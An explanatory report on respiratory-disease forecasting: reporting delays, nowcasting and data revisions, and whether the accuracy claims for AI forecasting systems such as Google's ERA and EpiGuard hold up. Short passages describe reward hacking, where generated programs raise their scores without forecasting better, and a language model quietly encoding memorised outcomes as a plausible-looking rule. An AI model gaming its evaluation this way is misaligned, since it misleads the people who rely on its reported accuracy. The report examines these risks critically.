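Even a good model with realistic intervals will forecast badly if it starts from a wrong count. The latest count tends to be at least slightly too low because health authorities publish it before every hospital or laboratory has reported, so a growing epidemic can look as if it is shrinking. Statistical corrections remove most of this error while reporting delays are steady, but they work much less well when the reporting itself changes.

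### From infection to published count

Someone who catches influenza enters the hospital data only after several delays. The illness takes time to become severe, and the hospital then has to test the patient and record the result. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* assumes an average of 3.6 days from infection to admission for influenza, 6.3 days for COVID-19 and 6.9 days for RSV. US hospitals total their admissions for the week ending Saturday and have until the following Tuesday to report them to CDC. CDC bases its weekly admission forecasts on the preliminary count released that Wednesday.

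A patient admitted on a Sunday first appears in a published count ten days later, and one admitted on a Saturday appears after four days. Patients are infected days before they are admitted, so the newest count reflects influenza infections from roughly 8 to 14 days earlier and COVID-19 infections from 10 to 16 days earlier. The lag can also differ between diseases in the same report. New Zealand's situation report of August 1, 2025, used COVID-19 data through July 27 but influenza and RSV data only through July 19.

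A delay that is the same for every patient, such as the wait from Saturday to Wednesday, makes the data old but doesn't change the shape of the curve. Delays that vary do more harm. The newest week is still missing its slow reports, so it looks too low beside earlier weeks, which have had time to fill in.

The date an agency assigns to each patient matters too. During the pandemic, Germany published a "7-day hospitalization incidence", which counted patients by the day a health office registered their positive test, not the day they entered hospital. Someone who tested positive on December 1 and entered hospital on December 12 was added to the figure for December 1. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first figure for a given day included only 50% to 60% of the eventual total, rising to about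 85% after two weeks. Even after 70 days, more than 3% was still missing.

From November 2021, Germany used this indicator to decide how strict its COVID-19 restrictions were, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9 hospitalizations per 100,000 people. The thresholds applied to the first published figure, which was typically more than 75% complete in Bremen but less than 50% complete in Saxony. A first value of 3 therefore usually meant a final value below 4 in Bremen and above 6 in Saxony. Wolffram and colleagues accept that a law needs a simple, unambiguous number, but they recommend nowcasts for every other purpose.

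### How published counts change later

Counts rise after publication as late reports arrive. In mid-November 2021, Saxony's hospitals had more COVID-19 patients than they could cope with, and the first published figures suddenly included a smaller share of hospitalizations. Delays tend to lengthen when hospitals are busy, so officials may get their least complete data in the worst weeks of a wave. Reports of deaths can take even longer. By mid-November 2026, CDC had received reports of five influenza deaths among children that season, but it warned that such reports may arrive weeks after the death.

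Counts can fall when authorities reclassify cases or delete mistakes. New Zealand's Public Health Agency first relies on a fast inpatient database that includes probable COVID-19 admissions, then uses hospitals' final clinical coding to reclassify some of them as unrelated to COVID-19. Hospitals have until 21 days after the end of the month of discharge to submit that coding, so the final code for a patient who goes home on July 1 may not arrive until August 21. On January 12 and 13, 2022, Bremen removed some hospitalizations from its records, presumably because the original reports were faulty.

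Sometimes an authority releases a backlog all at once. A backlog like this caused Ohio's spike in reported deaths in February 2021. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar release of cases. On July 16, 2020, San Antonio reported 4,810 cases that technical or administrative problems had delayed over the previous two weeks. These cases raised the seven-day average by 687 a day for a week. Spread over the two weeks they belonged to, they would have added about 344 a day.

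Holidays can distort two indicators in opposite directions. Reported US cases dipped around Thanksgiving and New Year's in the winter of 2020–21 because health departments were closed. The share of doctor visits involving COVID-19 rose at those times because people put off routine appointments. Holidays can also make early data less complete, as happened with Germany's first published figures after Easter 2022, which were much less complete than usual.

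Missing reports can also distort a percentage if the laboratories that haven't reported differ from the rest. In the week ending November 7, 2026, the share of tests positive for influenza rose in eight of the ten US health regions but fell in Region 9, which includes California, Arizona, Nevada and Hawaii. CDC noted that incomplete reporting could explain the fall. Influenza had started early in those states, so officials there couldn't tell whether the wave was easing or some reports were missing.

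Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured how common large revisions are in the US admission data. For each week of the 2024–25 season, they compared the latest COVID-19 count available to forecasters with the final count, across 52 states and territories. The two counts differed by 5% or less in 41% of state-weeks, by 10% to 25% in 22%, and by more than 25% in 18%.

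These revisions can make a forecast much less accurate. In the nine state-weeks with the largest revisions, the CDC ensemble's average WIS was 189, compared with 29.1 for the whole season. Part of the gap arises because the largest revisions tend to occur where there are many patients, which raises the WIS even without revisions. But Bracher and Funk's charts show the ensemble's forecasts following preliminary numbers that turned out to be wrong.

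### How a rise can look like a fall

Suppose a state's true weekly admissions are 100, 130 and 169, a rise of 30% a week. If all the reports for the first week are in, but only 90% for the second and 60% for the third, officials see 100, 117 and 101.

If $g$ is the true weekly growth factor and $c_t$ is the share of week $t$'s reports that have arrived, the growth factor that officials see is

$$g_{\text{seen}} = g\,\frac{c_t}{c_{t-1}}$$

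Here that is 1.3 × 0.6/0.9, or 0.87, which looks like a fall of 13%. With these delays, admissions would have to grow by more than 50% a week before the chart showed any rise.

A model that extends the latest trend predicts 88 admissions next week and 76 the week after. If growth continues at 30%, the true numbers will be 220 and 286. The missing reports make both the forecast's starting number and its growth rate too low. The baseline forecast of 101 would be closer. The prediction interval is unlikely to include 220 unless the program based the interval's width on errors from earlier forecasts that also started from incomplete counts.

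One remedy is to ignore the newest week. The model would then calculate growth of 17%, from 100 to 117, and predict 160 for next week. That forecast is much closer to 220 than 88 is, but it is still too low because the second week's count is also incomplete. Ignoring the newest week also discards a week of data when usable lead time is already short.

### Estimating the missing reports

A nowcast instead estimates what each count will be once the missing reports arrive. The simplest method divides each count by the share of reports expected to have arrived. In the example, 117 divided by 0.9 gives 130, and 101.4 (the unrounded third count) divided by 0.6 gives 169.

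Forecasters estimate those shares from a table that records when patients entered hospital and when their reports arrived. Statisticians call it a *reporting triangle* because reports that haven't arrived yet leave one corner empty.

| Week of admission | Reported the same week | Added one week later | Added two weeks later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 78 | 39 | Not yet known | 117 |
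| 3 | 101 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 101 |

The combined total for the first two weeks rose by 50%, from 138 to 207, when the next week's reports came in. The week 1 total then rose by 11%, from 90 to 100. Applying both increases to the latest count gives 101.4 × 1.5 × 1.11, which is again 169. Such methods come from insurance, where companies must estimate the cost of claims they haven't yet received.

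Officials can also use the table for a quick check without a model. The first reports for the three weeks were 60, 78 and 101, which shows the 30% weekly rise. Comparing this week's first report with last week's first report is much safer than comparing it with last week's updated count, as long as about the same share of reports arrives on time each week.

That share is never known exactly. If it could be between 50% and 70%, the true number for the third week could be between 145 and 203. Admissions are rising at every value in this range, so the nowcast corrects the apparent fall. But growth from the second week could be between 11% and 56%, and that difference grows as the forecast extends further ahead. The next table extends the latest growth rate from each starting point.

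| Treatment of the latest count | Forecast for week 4 | Forecast for week 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Use it as published | 88 | 76 |
| Leave out the latest week | 160 | 187 |
| Assume it is 70% complete | 161 | 180 |
| Assume it is 60% complete | 220 | 286 |
| Assume it is 50% complete | 316 | 494 |

A forecaster who puts only the middle nowcast of 169 into the model will therefore get a forecast interval that is too narrow. It is better to run the model from many plausible values of the latest count and combine the results.

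### How accurate nowcasts have been

Most tests of nowcasting use past data, which can hide problems that arise in real time. Wolffram and colleagues instead tested eight methods live and registered their evaluation plan in advance. Every day from November 22, 2021, to April 29, 2022, each method estimated the final German hospitalization incidence for that day and the 28 days before it. The researchers compared these estimates with the data as they stood on August 8, 2022.

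Nationally, most of the methods had a WIS about 80% lower than the uncorrected data did. If a count starts 45% too low, cutting that error by 80% would leave an error of about 9%. Uncorrected data are a weak baseline, because they are known to be incomplete. Still, all eight methods gave a good general picture of the current level and trend, including at times when the raw numbers appeared to be falling and the true numbers were not.

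The intervals were less successful. Almost all the methods were overconfident, mainly because most teams ignored reports that arrived more than about 40 days late, which made their estimates slightly too low. For the current day, the intervals were wide enough to cover this error. For days further back, most reports were in, so the intervals were narrow and the final number was often above them. For dates four weeks earlier, some methods' intervals contained hardly any of the final numbers.

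The best single method nationally, from a team at the Technical University of Ilmenau, reduced the WIS by about 90%. It estimated how likely people in each age group were to enter hospital after a positive test, then applied those probabilities to recent cases. It also allowed for delays of up to 84 days and based its intervals on its own past errors. Some of its success was probably luck, because it tended to overestimate how many reports would arrive within 84 days, which made up for the later reports it ignored.

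Using case counts also made the Ilmenau method's estimates too high for a while in January 2022, when the milder Omicron variant replaced Delta and a smaller share of cases needed hospital care. The other methods didn't have this problem because they used only hospital data.

A team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used little more than the multiplication shown above, with intervals based on past errors. The method's central estimates were less accurate than those of some other methods, partly because it ignored differences between weekdays and so often estimated too few hospitalizations on Mondays and too many on Fridays and Saturdays. But over the most recent week, its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and most of the more elaborate methods did not achieve this. The method improved considerably when the team later reran it with a maximum delay of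 80 days. A health department without specialist statisticians could reasonably start with a method like this one.

The most accurate nowcast for the current day and the seven before it was an ensemble that averaged the eight methods' quantiles. Just after Easter 2022, however, one method gave an extremely wide interval for Lower Saxony. This made the averaged interval much too wide but did not affect an ensemble that used the median.

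All the methods assumed that either recent reporting delays or the recent share of cases entering hospital would continue. The ensemble's estimates were therefore too low in Saxony when reporting broke down and nationally after Easter, and too high in Bremen just before the state deleted its faulty records. In Saxony's case, the researchers knew about the problem and posted a warning on their website, which would have been more informative to an official than the ensemble's interval.

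Which number a nowcast should predict is also debatable. The German indicator included people who tested positive and entered hospital much later, perhaps for another reason. Wolffram and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation counting only reports that arrived within 40 days. Most methods then had better scores and coverage, and the ensembles did best. This narrower definition is probably more useful to a hospital planner, since admissions long after a positive test give little information about current demand for COVID-19 care.

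### Why forecasters need old versions of the data

Forecasters can't build a reporting triangle from the final data alone. They need each *data vintage*, meaning the data as they stood on a given date. Many agencies overwrite old numbers, so the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon began archiving them. Its database, which Reinhart and colleagues describe, stores each value with the date the event happened and the date the value was published. A user can see what the June numbers were on July 1 and on August 1. Delphi's *National Healthcare Safety Network Respiratory Hospitalizations* describes a newer part of the archive that includes preliminary and final US hospital admissions.

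Vintages, the saved copies of the data as they stood on each past date, are useful for training models as well as for nowcasting. A model trained on final data learns what happens after a complete count of 101, but in use it will receive an incomplete count of 101 that is later revised to 169. If it trains on first reports, it can learn to allow for the difference. Vintages are also essential for fair tests, because a model tested on revised numbers has information that no forecaster had at the time.

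The archive shows which revisions a model may be able to predict. Reinhart and colleagues found that first estimates from medical insurance claims typically differed from the final value by more than 10% and took about 30 days to come within 5% of it. But these errors were fairly regular in each place. In the summer of 2020, for example, first estimates of the share of doctor visits for COVID-like illness were consistently too low in New York, while in June they were too high in Arizona. A model fitted separately to each state could correct much of this error. Large revisions to official case and death counts were harder to predict because they mostly came from occasional audits and backlogs.

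Machine-learning programs can learn patterns of regular revisions directly from data. In *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data*, Guan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a system that combines neural networks with a transmission model. They used pairs of COVID-19 case series, one as reported at the time and the other after revisions had ended. The system's nowcasting error was about 20% lower than that of a standard neural network in Bogotá and 82% lower in the United States.

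The evidence for this system is still limited. The test used past data and only four training periods, which differed by one week each, and it evaluated single-number estimates rather than intervals. The Bogotá version also used synthetic credit card records. A more informative test would compare the system with the simple division by completeness, in real time and through a disruption like Saxony's.

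Some forecasters have avoided the problem by using data that don't pass through the same reporting system. Delphi's Facebook survey asked people whether they knew anyone nearby with COVID-like symptoms, and its results for the San Antonio area showed no spike when the city released its backlog. Google searches are another option, and *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) points out that search data are available immediately, while US influenza admissions arrive a week late. But people may search more because of news coverage, so these sources are better as a check on official counts than as a replacement.

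### When revisions go in both directions

New Zealand's 2025 winter program shows why a correction for late reports isn't always enough. From June to October, its researchers sent health officials 15 reports on COVID-19, influenza and RSV. After the season, they compared their estimates with the data then available.

Their real-time estimates of COVID-19 admissions were too high for most of the season, probably because the counts they received kept changing. The health agency revised some days' counts in several successive updates, and some changes came when it decided that certain admissions were not related to COVID-19. Case counts, however, mostly rose when revised, as late reports added to the newest counts a week later. In late July, the incomplete counts made cases appear to be falling faster than they were.

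Dividing the reported counts by an expected completeness below 100% would have improved the case estimates but made the admissions estimates even worse. Influenza and RSV admissions needed little correction because the agency revised each day's number at most once.

The researchers knew before the season that the data would be revised, but they couldn't estimate by how much because they had only one version of the data from earlier years. They now have a small archive of 15 updates from 2025, and they suggest using it to estimate the probability that a day's final count will be $n$, given that the count was $m$ after $s$ days. Unlike a simple completeness factor, this method allows a count to go down as well as up.

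### When hospitals stop reporting

Hospitals that stop reporting leave a permanent gap in the data, unlike hospitals that report late. If hospitals with 40% of a state's patients stop reporting, reported admissions fall by 40% even if nothing else changes. A nowcast based on past delays will treat the missing reports as late.

Compulsory reporting by US hospitals paused on May 1, 2024, according to CDC's *COVID-19 Hospital Data Reporting* (2024). Hospitals could still report voluntarily. On May 10, CDC switched its main source of COVID-19 and influenza hospitalization data to RESP-NET, a network that monitors hospitalizations in selected areas. Such a network can show the national trend, but it can't replace a count from every state.

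The gap affected planning for the next winter. CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook* (2024), an October update, acknowledged that the agency lacked comprehensive hospital data for the summer. CDC relied on the COVID-19 part of RESP-NET, which put the summer peak at 4.8 hospitalizations per 100,000 people. It expected a higher peak in winter, but the winter peak was 4.2. Complete summer data might not have prevented this error, since CDC also had to guess which variants would emerge.

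Reporting became compulsory again on November 1, 2024, and now included RSV. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, warned that it could end its agreement with a hospital that consistently failed to report. CDC's *Weekly Hospital Respiratory Data (HRD) Metrics by Jurisdiction* therefore has six months of voluntary data between two compulsory periods. A machine-learning model trained on it as one continuous series may treat the loss of some hospitals' reports in May 2024 as a fall in illness. The voluntary months were mostly quiet for influenza, but they included a summer wave of COVID-19, so the record of that wave is incomplete.

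The federal shutdown in autumn 2025 interrupted the publication of data but not the legal duty to report it. In mid-November, IZ Summit Partners (2025), an immunization group, reported that the halt in CDC's online updates also affected hospital and forecasting data, although some key staff were still working. States monitored disease through their own laboratories and regional contacts. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *ED flu visits rise in children*, CDC's November 14 update was the first national picture since September. Four days later, Axios' *Health data staggers back post-shutdown* (2025) reported that the wastewater data still dated from before the shutdown. Influenza admissions began to rise that month, so officials who relied on CDC's public data had no recent national trend to compare with the first weeks of the rise.

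When hospital counts are missing or incomplete, forecasters can estimate admissions from emergency department visits, which hospitals report through a separate system. CDC did this for 48 states when it fitted the COVID-19 scenario model behind its 2025–26 outlook, and it used past hospital reports for the other two. In its later evaluation, CDC said that its estimates had recently diverged from the admissions hospitals reported.

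CDC's evaluation doesn't explain the divergence, but any such estimate depends on the share of visits that lead to admission. If 100 visits used to lead to 10 admissions and now lead to 7, an estimate based on the old ratio will be 43% too high. The Ilmenau nowcasts went wrong in much the same way when Omicron arrived.

The choice of data probably doesn't explain why the model overestimated the winter peak. When CDC refitted the model to hospital-reported admissions, its projections for the fall and winter barely changed, though CDC has not published that analysis. The height of the observed peak also depends on the data source, so officials should judge a projection against the same kind of data that the forecasters used to make it.

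## Can the accuracy claims for new AI forecasting systems be trusted?

Google researchers reported that their AI system, which writes forecasting programs, would have beaten CDC's COVID-19 ensemble by 11% in the 2024–25 season. Most, perhaps all, of that gain came from corrected counts that were unavailable when the real forecasts were due. Still, Google submitted live forecasts the next winter using a revised version of the system, and they ranked at or near the top. The system was good, but the 11% figure was poor evidence of that, and a health department considering a less well-known product may have only a similar retrospective comparison to judge it by.

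### How the system writes a forecasting program

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). ERA has a language model write forecasting programs and revise them to lower their weighted interval score (WIS) on past weeks. Each COVID-19 run produced 2,000 programs.

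If ERA always revised the best program, it could get stuck making small changes to one idea. It therefore gives a bonus to programs it has rarely built on, and picks the program $u$ with the highest value of

$$r_u + \frac{c}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V_u}$$

Here $r_u$ is the rank of program $u$, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and $n$ is the number of programs so far. $V_u$ is one plus the number of programs descended from $u$, $N$ is the sum of $V$ over all programs, and $c$, which the researchers set to 1, controls the size of the bonus. If there are 100 programs and $N$ is 400, a program ranked 0.95 with 19 descendants scores 0.96, while one ranked 0.90 with no descendants scores 1.00. ERA therefore revises the lower-ranked program.

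The researchers also gave the language model the short descriptions that teams had posted of their hub models, and asked it to combine the models in pairs. One successful hybrid joined a model of disease transmission to a statistical model that responds quickly to recent counts. Another started from the average seasonal pattern and used boosted trees to predict short-term departures from it. Both are sensible designs that a human forecaster might have tried.

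### An 11% gain on revised data

The main test covered forecasts for 52 states and territories, zero to three weeks ahead. For each forecasting period, ERA chose a program based on its performance over the preceding six weeks and used it to forecast. Its forecasts averaged a WIS of 25.9, compared with 29.1 for CDC's ensemble.

Choosing the program on earlier weeks was a sensible precaution, but all of ERA's data came from a single copy dated May 1, 2025. A forecast for early January therefore started from December counts that already included months of late reports and corrections. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that they ignored the difference between these counts and the ones available at the time.

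*Information leakage* occurs when a model is tested with information that would not have been available at the time of the forecast. Leakage can make even the simplest method look good. Suppose a state first reports 100 admissions for the latest week and later corrects the number to 120, and the final count for the next week is 125. A forecaster who uses the latest number as the forecast for the next week predicts 100 and is off by 25. If someone tests the same method a year later on corrected data, it predicts 120 and is off by only 5.

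A University of Virginia researcher who had submitted forecasts to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub raised the problem in a blog post, *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), the same month the paper first appeared. The researcher warned that models with strong results on past data had failed in real time, partly because of such corrections, and wanted to see live results before calling the system a breakthrough.

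Bracher and Funk later obtained Google's forecasts from the researchers and measured how much the revisions mattered. They grouped 1,430 combinations of state and week by how far the latest count available at the time differed from the final count. The table compares the two forecasts within each group. A ratio below 1 means Google's forecast was better.

| Later change in the latest count | Share of state-weeks | Google's WIS ÷ ensemble's WIS | Same ratio, including all less-revised groups |
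|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 | 0.89 |

The two forecasts were equally accurate where the count barely changed, but Google's WIS was 31% lower where the count changed by more than a quarter. Grouping the changes by number of patients instead of by percentage shows a similar pattern. The ratio of Google's WIS to the other forecast's was 1.01 for changes of at most one admission and 0.81 for changes of more than 25.

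A few weeks account for a large share of the difference between Google and the ensemble. Forecasts with a reference date of December 28, 2024, when holiday reporting made the counts unreliable, account for 28% of it. The nine state-weeks with the largest revisions make up less than 1% of the data but account for 20% of the difference. In those nine, Google's average WIS was less than half the ensemble's.

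Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the whole gain, but their table alone doesn't quite prove that. Google's WIS was still 7% lower than the ensemble's without the most heavily revised group, and 8% lower where counts changed by only 1% to 5%. Leakage may explain this too, because the state-weeks were sorted only by revisions to the latest count, and earlier weeks may also have changed. Settling the question would require rerunning ERA on each week's data as they stood at the time, which Bracher and Funk did not do. Still, the least-revised state-weeks are the fairest comparison in the data, and there the ensemble was just as good, though Bracher and Funk say that matching it is impressive.

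Another of Google's results fits their explanation. ERA wrote its own versions of eight hub models from the teams' descriptions, and six did better than the originals. Unlike the originals, the copies did not have to use preliminary counts. The two copies that did worse lacked outside data that the original teams had used. ERA's search may have produced some of the improvement, but the test can't separate its effect from that of the better data.

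Leakage can also lead a developer to choose the wrong program. A program that gives less weight to the newest count has no advantage when every count is final, so a developer who runs the search on final data may discard it. But that program could forecast better in January, when a third of the reports are missing.

### The live season

In 2025–26 Google submitted forecasts to the hubs, where it had to work from the same incomplete counts as the other teams. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's forecasts consistently matched or outperformed CDC's ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV.

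The system had changed since the *Nature* paper. It still used a language model and a search through programs, but it now combined different kinds of programs into an ensemble instead of choosing one. An automated judge also checked whether each program followed the scientific theory it was supposed to implement. In separate tests on past data, scoring the programs on the log scale prevented *reward hacking*, in which a program improves its score without forecasting better.

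By April 2026, Google's forecasts were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, according to Google Research (2026). RSV had no public leaderboard, and Google based its claim of similar success there on its own analysis. Bracher and Funk, who had no part in the project, describe the model as leading for all three diseases. In September, Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google's model had come first in CDC's influenza evaluation. CDC's own ensemble came 7th of 39. CDC ranked only models that had submitted at least 75% of the required forecasts, so a model could not come first by forecasting only in quiet weeks.

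This is far better evidence than the 11%, because the forecasts were recorded before anyone knew the outcomes. It doesn't show that the earlier figure was right, because the method had changed and, as Bracher and Funk point out, a model's relative performance can vary a lot over time.

Hines and colleagues found that performance varied from season to season, so first place in one season is also an uncertain guide to the next. It is also no longer rare for a single model to beat an ensemble. Five models besides Google's finished above CDC's ensemble in 2025–26. Schienle reports that in the German real-time test of 2024–25, the ensemble did not consistently beat the individual models, although ensembles had done so in earlier projects.

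Officials should also find out how Google's forecasts did in late December and mid-January, when CDC's ensemble missed the turning points. A model could have missed them too and still ranked first if it missed by less or did better in other weeks. Google Research's account ranks models by their WIS on the log scale and gives no coverage figures. Delphi charts the coverage of the 50% and 90% intervals by forecast date for two Google influenza entries, FluEns and FluBoostQR, so officials can check those weeks.

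Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician who helped lead the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in 2021, co-authored the live study. He also runs the two public leaderboards and, according to Google Research, consulted on the project. This conflict of interest is fairly limited because the forecasts are dated, the hubs archive them and anyone can recalculate the scores. CDC has also evaluated the influenza forecasts separately. Reich and his co-authors had more freedom to choose which comparisons to report, so an independent evaluation of the COVID-19 and RSV forecasts would be useful.

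Officials who used CDC's combined influenza forecast last winter were already relying in small part on Google's model, which was one of many in the ensemble.

### Luck, easy weeks and memory

Even with the right data vintages, a test on past data can substantially overstate accuracy if developers pick the best of many programs, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose 2,000 programs are equally good, with a true average WIS of 30, and chance typically moves each one's measured score by 1 point. If their luck is independent, the best of them will score about 26.6, an apparent improvement of 11%, but it will average 30 in new weeks. Programs that descend from one another share some of their luck, so the effect would be smaller in a system like ERA, but not zero.

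The remedy is to choose the model on one set of weeks and score it on another, as Aygün and colleagues did in the main ERA test. In a comparison on an influenza task, however, they report scores from the same weeks used to choose the programs. The WIS was 72.70 for ERA with the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 92.39 for the best of 1,000 separate attempts by the same language model. Each figure is the best of three experiments. These results are evidence that ERA searches well, but a hospital can't use them to judge how accurate the winning program will be next winter.

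The test period can also be too short or too easy. According to the paper's abstract, ERA produced 14 models that outperformed CDC's ensemble. That comparison used three reference dates, from April 5 to April 19, 2025, well after the winter wave. It included 624 forecasts for each model, across 52 places and four horizons, but these are far from independent because epidemics in different states tend to move together. The 14 were also the winners among more than 30 strategies. The researchers had chosen the program for each strategy using earlier weeks, but they identified the winners from the April results, so an official in March could not have known which strategies would win.

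The live season was longer and harder, but it too was only one season. It had one national influenza peak and a small winter COVID-19 wave, so its results can't show how well the system would forecast a new virus or a variant that reverses a decline.

A language model's training data may also describe the outbreak it is tested on. If asked to forecast the previous winter's wave, a model trained on text from 2025 could repeat the peak date from that text. A language model that writes forecasting programs could use the same information less visibly, for example by adding a rule that raises forecasts in a particular week. People can inspect the code, but such a rule may look like an ordinary seasonal adjustment.

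It is hard to rule out after the fact that a language model's training data included information about the test period. In the influenza comparison, ERA's weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) was 93.07 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.70 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model is very likely better at programming, but its training data may also include more about the test period, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

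Pretrained forecasting models have the same weakness. These are neural networks trained on a huge collection of data series so that they can forecast a new series without further training. If the collection includes the test series, the result means little. Aygün and colleagues mention that GIFT-Eval, a general forecasting benchmark, changed its rules in August 2025 because this kind of leakage was widespread. A fair test uses live forecasts, or only weeks after the model's training data ends.

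### Applying the tests to EpiGuard

*EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-warning platform from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that covers more than 50 diseases. A language model plans the work, and the platform collects official data, makes a forecast and writes a report with a risk level. The researchers report that its forecasts were 9.68% better than those of the best competing system on Chinese data and 14.04% better on US data.

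Those percentages come from past data. The Chinese set has five series of test positivity for respiratory infections, and the US set has case counts for ten notifiable diseases. The researchers tested on the last fifth of each series, predicting four weeks at a time. According to the references, the data were downloaded on July 30 and August 7, 2026, and the weekly US counts are subject to revision. The paper describes no attempt to restore the counts that were available on each forecast date, so the test has the same weakness as Google's. This leakage of later revisions may matter less for the ranking, because the competing systems used the same data, but all the errors may be smaller than they would be in real use.

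EpiGuard also chooses among more than 30 forecasting models. It hides the last four weeks of data, tests how well each model predicts them, and uses the one with the smallest error. Four weeks is very little evidence for choosing among so many models. The selected model may just have happened to fit the past month, and it could be the wrong one when an epidemic is about to change direction.

The researchers also tested single pretrained models without this selection step, and their results suggest that selection improves accuracy only slightly. In the table, lower scores are better. MASE is the average error divided by that of a simple benchmark forecast, and RMSE gives large errors more weight.

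| System | China, MASE | China, RMSE | US, MASE | US, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpiGuard | 1.38 | 1.42 | 0.90 | 30.45 |
| Best competing system | 1.54 | 1.56 | 1.09 | 34.08 |
| Toto 2.0 alone | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.94 | 30.51 |
| Moirai 2.0 alone | 1.62 | 1.80 | 0.92 | 29.72 |

Toto 2.0 on its own beat EpiGuard on both Chinese measures and was slightly behind it on the US ones. Moirai 2.0 on its own had the lowest US RMSE. Wei and colleagues reasonably reply that no single model was best everywhere, so a platform needs some way to choose. But someone who had used Toto 2.0 for everything would have done about as well as EpiGuard. The main comparison also leaves out the method of repeating the latest number, although it is among the 30. And because Toto 2.0, Moirai 2.0 and several others are pretrained, a buyer would need to know whether their training data overlapped with the test period.

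The paper evaluates single-number forecasts, so it doesn't report coverage, which is how often the actual value falls within a forecast's predicted range. Its evidence for early warning is a case study in which EpiGuard predicted a rise in cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before the official notice. One successful example doesn't show how often the platform misses outbreaks or raises false alarms.

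False alarms could be common under the published rules. The platform issues at least a "watch" whenever the latest count is at or above the median of past counts, and "critical" when it is in the top tenth. If future weeks resemble past ones, about half of them will be at "watch" or higher, and one in ten will be "critical", even with no unusual outbreak. The problem is worse for rare diseases. If a state had no measles in more than 90% of past weeks, the threshold for "critical" is zero, so a week with no cases would meet it under the formula. The working platform presumably handles this differently, but a buyer should check.

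EpiGuard may still forecast well, but the published test doesn't provide most of the information a health department would need before relying on it. A season of live forecasts would provide much of that information.

### Questions to put to a supplier

1. Which of these forecasts did you submit before the outcome was known, and where can we find the dated files? A hub's archive is the best answer. Charts that the supplier drew afterward are not a substitute.

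2. For tests on past data, what exactly did the data look like on each forecast date? Ask the supplier to run the simple baseline twice, once on those data and once on the final counts. If final counts improve the baseline by about 10%, then a claimed 10% advantage from a test on final counts may be worth nothing.

3. How many models and versions did you try, and on which weeks did you choose the winner? The accuracy figure should come from other weeks, and they should include at least one full rise and fall.

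4. When does the training data end for every language model or pretrained forecaster in the system? Results from before that date are weak evidence, even if the supplier never deliberately showed the model the answers.

5. How does the system compare with CDC's ensemble, which costs us nothing, and with repeating the latest number? A state should ask for its own results, on both the natural and the log scale.

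6. What share of outcomes fell inside your 95% intervals in late December 2025 and mid-January 2026? Any supplier that was forecasting US influenza admissions last winter can answer this. One that offers only a seasonal average should be asked again.

7. Is the product we would buy the same version that you tested? Google's system changed substantially between its two tests. Frequent updates may be improvements, but each one makes the old record less relevant.

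8. What happens when hospitals don't report? In the ERA test, the researchers replaced missing values with zeros to keep the programs running. In live use, a system that does this could treat a reporting failure as the end of an epidemic.

9. Who calculated the scores, and does the supplier pay them? A financial tie is less worrying if the forecasts and the scoring code are public, because someone else can then repeat the calculation.

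10. Will you forecast for us for one season before we rely on the results? For state admissions, the supplier can submit to CDC's hubs. For a city or a single hospital system, it can send the department a dated file every week, and the department can score the files itself in the spring.

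## What happened when officials relied on forecasts?

Governments consulted forecasts or projections when making some of the largest decisions of the pandemic, but there is hardly any evidence that doing so left people better off. The documented cases are also weak evidence about machine learning, because they involved other methods. The White House relied on a fitted curve in spring 2020, while the British government and Austin, Texas, used transmission models. Anyone who receives a machine-learning forecast can still learn from these cases, because much of the damage came from how people presented and read the numbers.

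### IHME's curve and the White House

On March 29, 2020, Deborah Birx of the White House coronavirus task force pointed reporters to a new website from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research center at the University of Washington. *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (Shefrin, 2020) describes the briefing, at which Birx said that the task force had reviewed 12 groups' forecasts and that IHME's were in line with its own. The White House expected 100,000 to 200,000 US deaths with containment measures and about 2.2 million without them, and recommended extending distancing measures.

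IHME's model was a statistical curve fit, not machine learning, and it didn't represent infection. KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* explains that IHME took the rise and fall of deaths in places where the epidemic had started earlier, first Wuhan and then 19 cities in Italy and Spain, and estimated where the US was on the same bell-shaped curve. A bell curve falls as fast as it rises, so the model placed about half of the deaths after the peak. By April 15, a few days after the apparent peak, the US had recorded 26,922 deaths, and IHME was projecting a total of 60,308, a little more than double.

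On April 16 the White House published a plan for reopening the economy that encouraged states to start on May 1. Deaths passed 60,000 before the end of April and 125,000 by July 1, according to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*. On May 4 IHME raised its projection to about 135,000 deaths. KFF Health News reported in *Internal Trump Administration Model Projects Deaths Nearly Doubling As States Relax Restrictions* that IHME's director, Christopher Murray, blamed the states' "premature relaxation of social distancing".

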